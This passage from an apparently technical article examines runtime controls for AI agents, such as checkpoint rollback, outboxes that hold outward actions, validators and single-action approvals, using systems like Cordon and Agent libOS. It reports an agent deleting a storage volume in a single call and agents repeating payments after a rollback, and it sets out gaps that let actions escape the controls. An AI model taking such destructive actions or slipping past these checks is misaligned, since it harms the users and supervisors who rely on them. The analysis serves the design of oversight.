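| The checkpoint has no record of an outside effect | the agent repeats a payment |

Wu, Li and colleagues found that these failures were common in 1,735 runs across five systems, though the pattern differed between systems. Broader checkpoints did not remove the problem, because even a copy of a whole virtual machine does not include the records at the supplier's bank.

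Some runtimes exclude certain records from a rollback. When Zhang's Agent libOS restores a checkpoint, it keeps the history of approvals and outside effects. If someone starts a second agent from the checkpoint, the runtime removes permissions that an administrator has since revoked or that allow only a limited number of uses.

Delaying an action creates a similar problem. Suppose the agent reads an account balance at nine o'clock, and the payment waits in the outbox until a supervisor approves it at ten. Another teller may have emptied the account by then. Two-phase commit would have locked the account, but Cordon has no lock on an outside service. The payment would then fail. Cordon commits files and releases outward actions separately, so the workspace might already contain a note that the bank had paid the invoice.

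### Actions whose results the agent needs

An outbox works for chat messages because the agent seldom needs a reply before it continues. Other actions produce results that the next step needs. For example, the order agent in the Jakarta draft should ship goods only after the payment clears, but a payment cannot clear while it is still in an outbox. A runtime could release the payment first and treat the rest of the order as a new transaction. If shipping then failed, the shop would have to refund the customer, as in a saga.

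Cordon's prototype seems to make an exception of this kind for commands. It blocks their network access by default, but when a tool declares that it needs the network, the prototype lets the command contact approved hosts and records the traffic. Those requests apparently reach the hosts before the validator has examined the task.

Cordon's guarantees are also limited to tools whose effects it can observe. It either blocks unsupported tools or records that they have crossed the boundary, and Chen and colleagues do not claim that it can reverse their effects.

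### When the validator is wrong

Holding back an action is useful only if a person or program then decides correctly whether to release it. Cordon's validator can err in both directions. In the log example, the summary might say only that a disk was full, but because it came from a file containing a secret, Cordon would withhold this harmless message from an unauthorised channel until someone approved it. If Cordon failed to record that the summary came from the logs, it could release a message that contained the key.

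Rules about quantity have gaps too. One of Cordon's rules stops a task that deletes more files than a set limit. That limit could interrupt a legitimate clean-up. A rule that counts deletions also would not have stopped the PocketOS agent, which deleted one volume with a single call. Stopping it would have required a different rule, such as a limit on which resources the agent may touch.

Cordon refers some decisions to people and, like Agent libOS, limits each approval to a particular action. Its approval requests therefore resemble the single-action prompts that users of Anthropic's coding agent nearly always approve.
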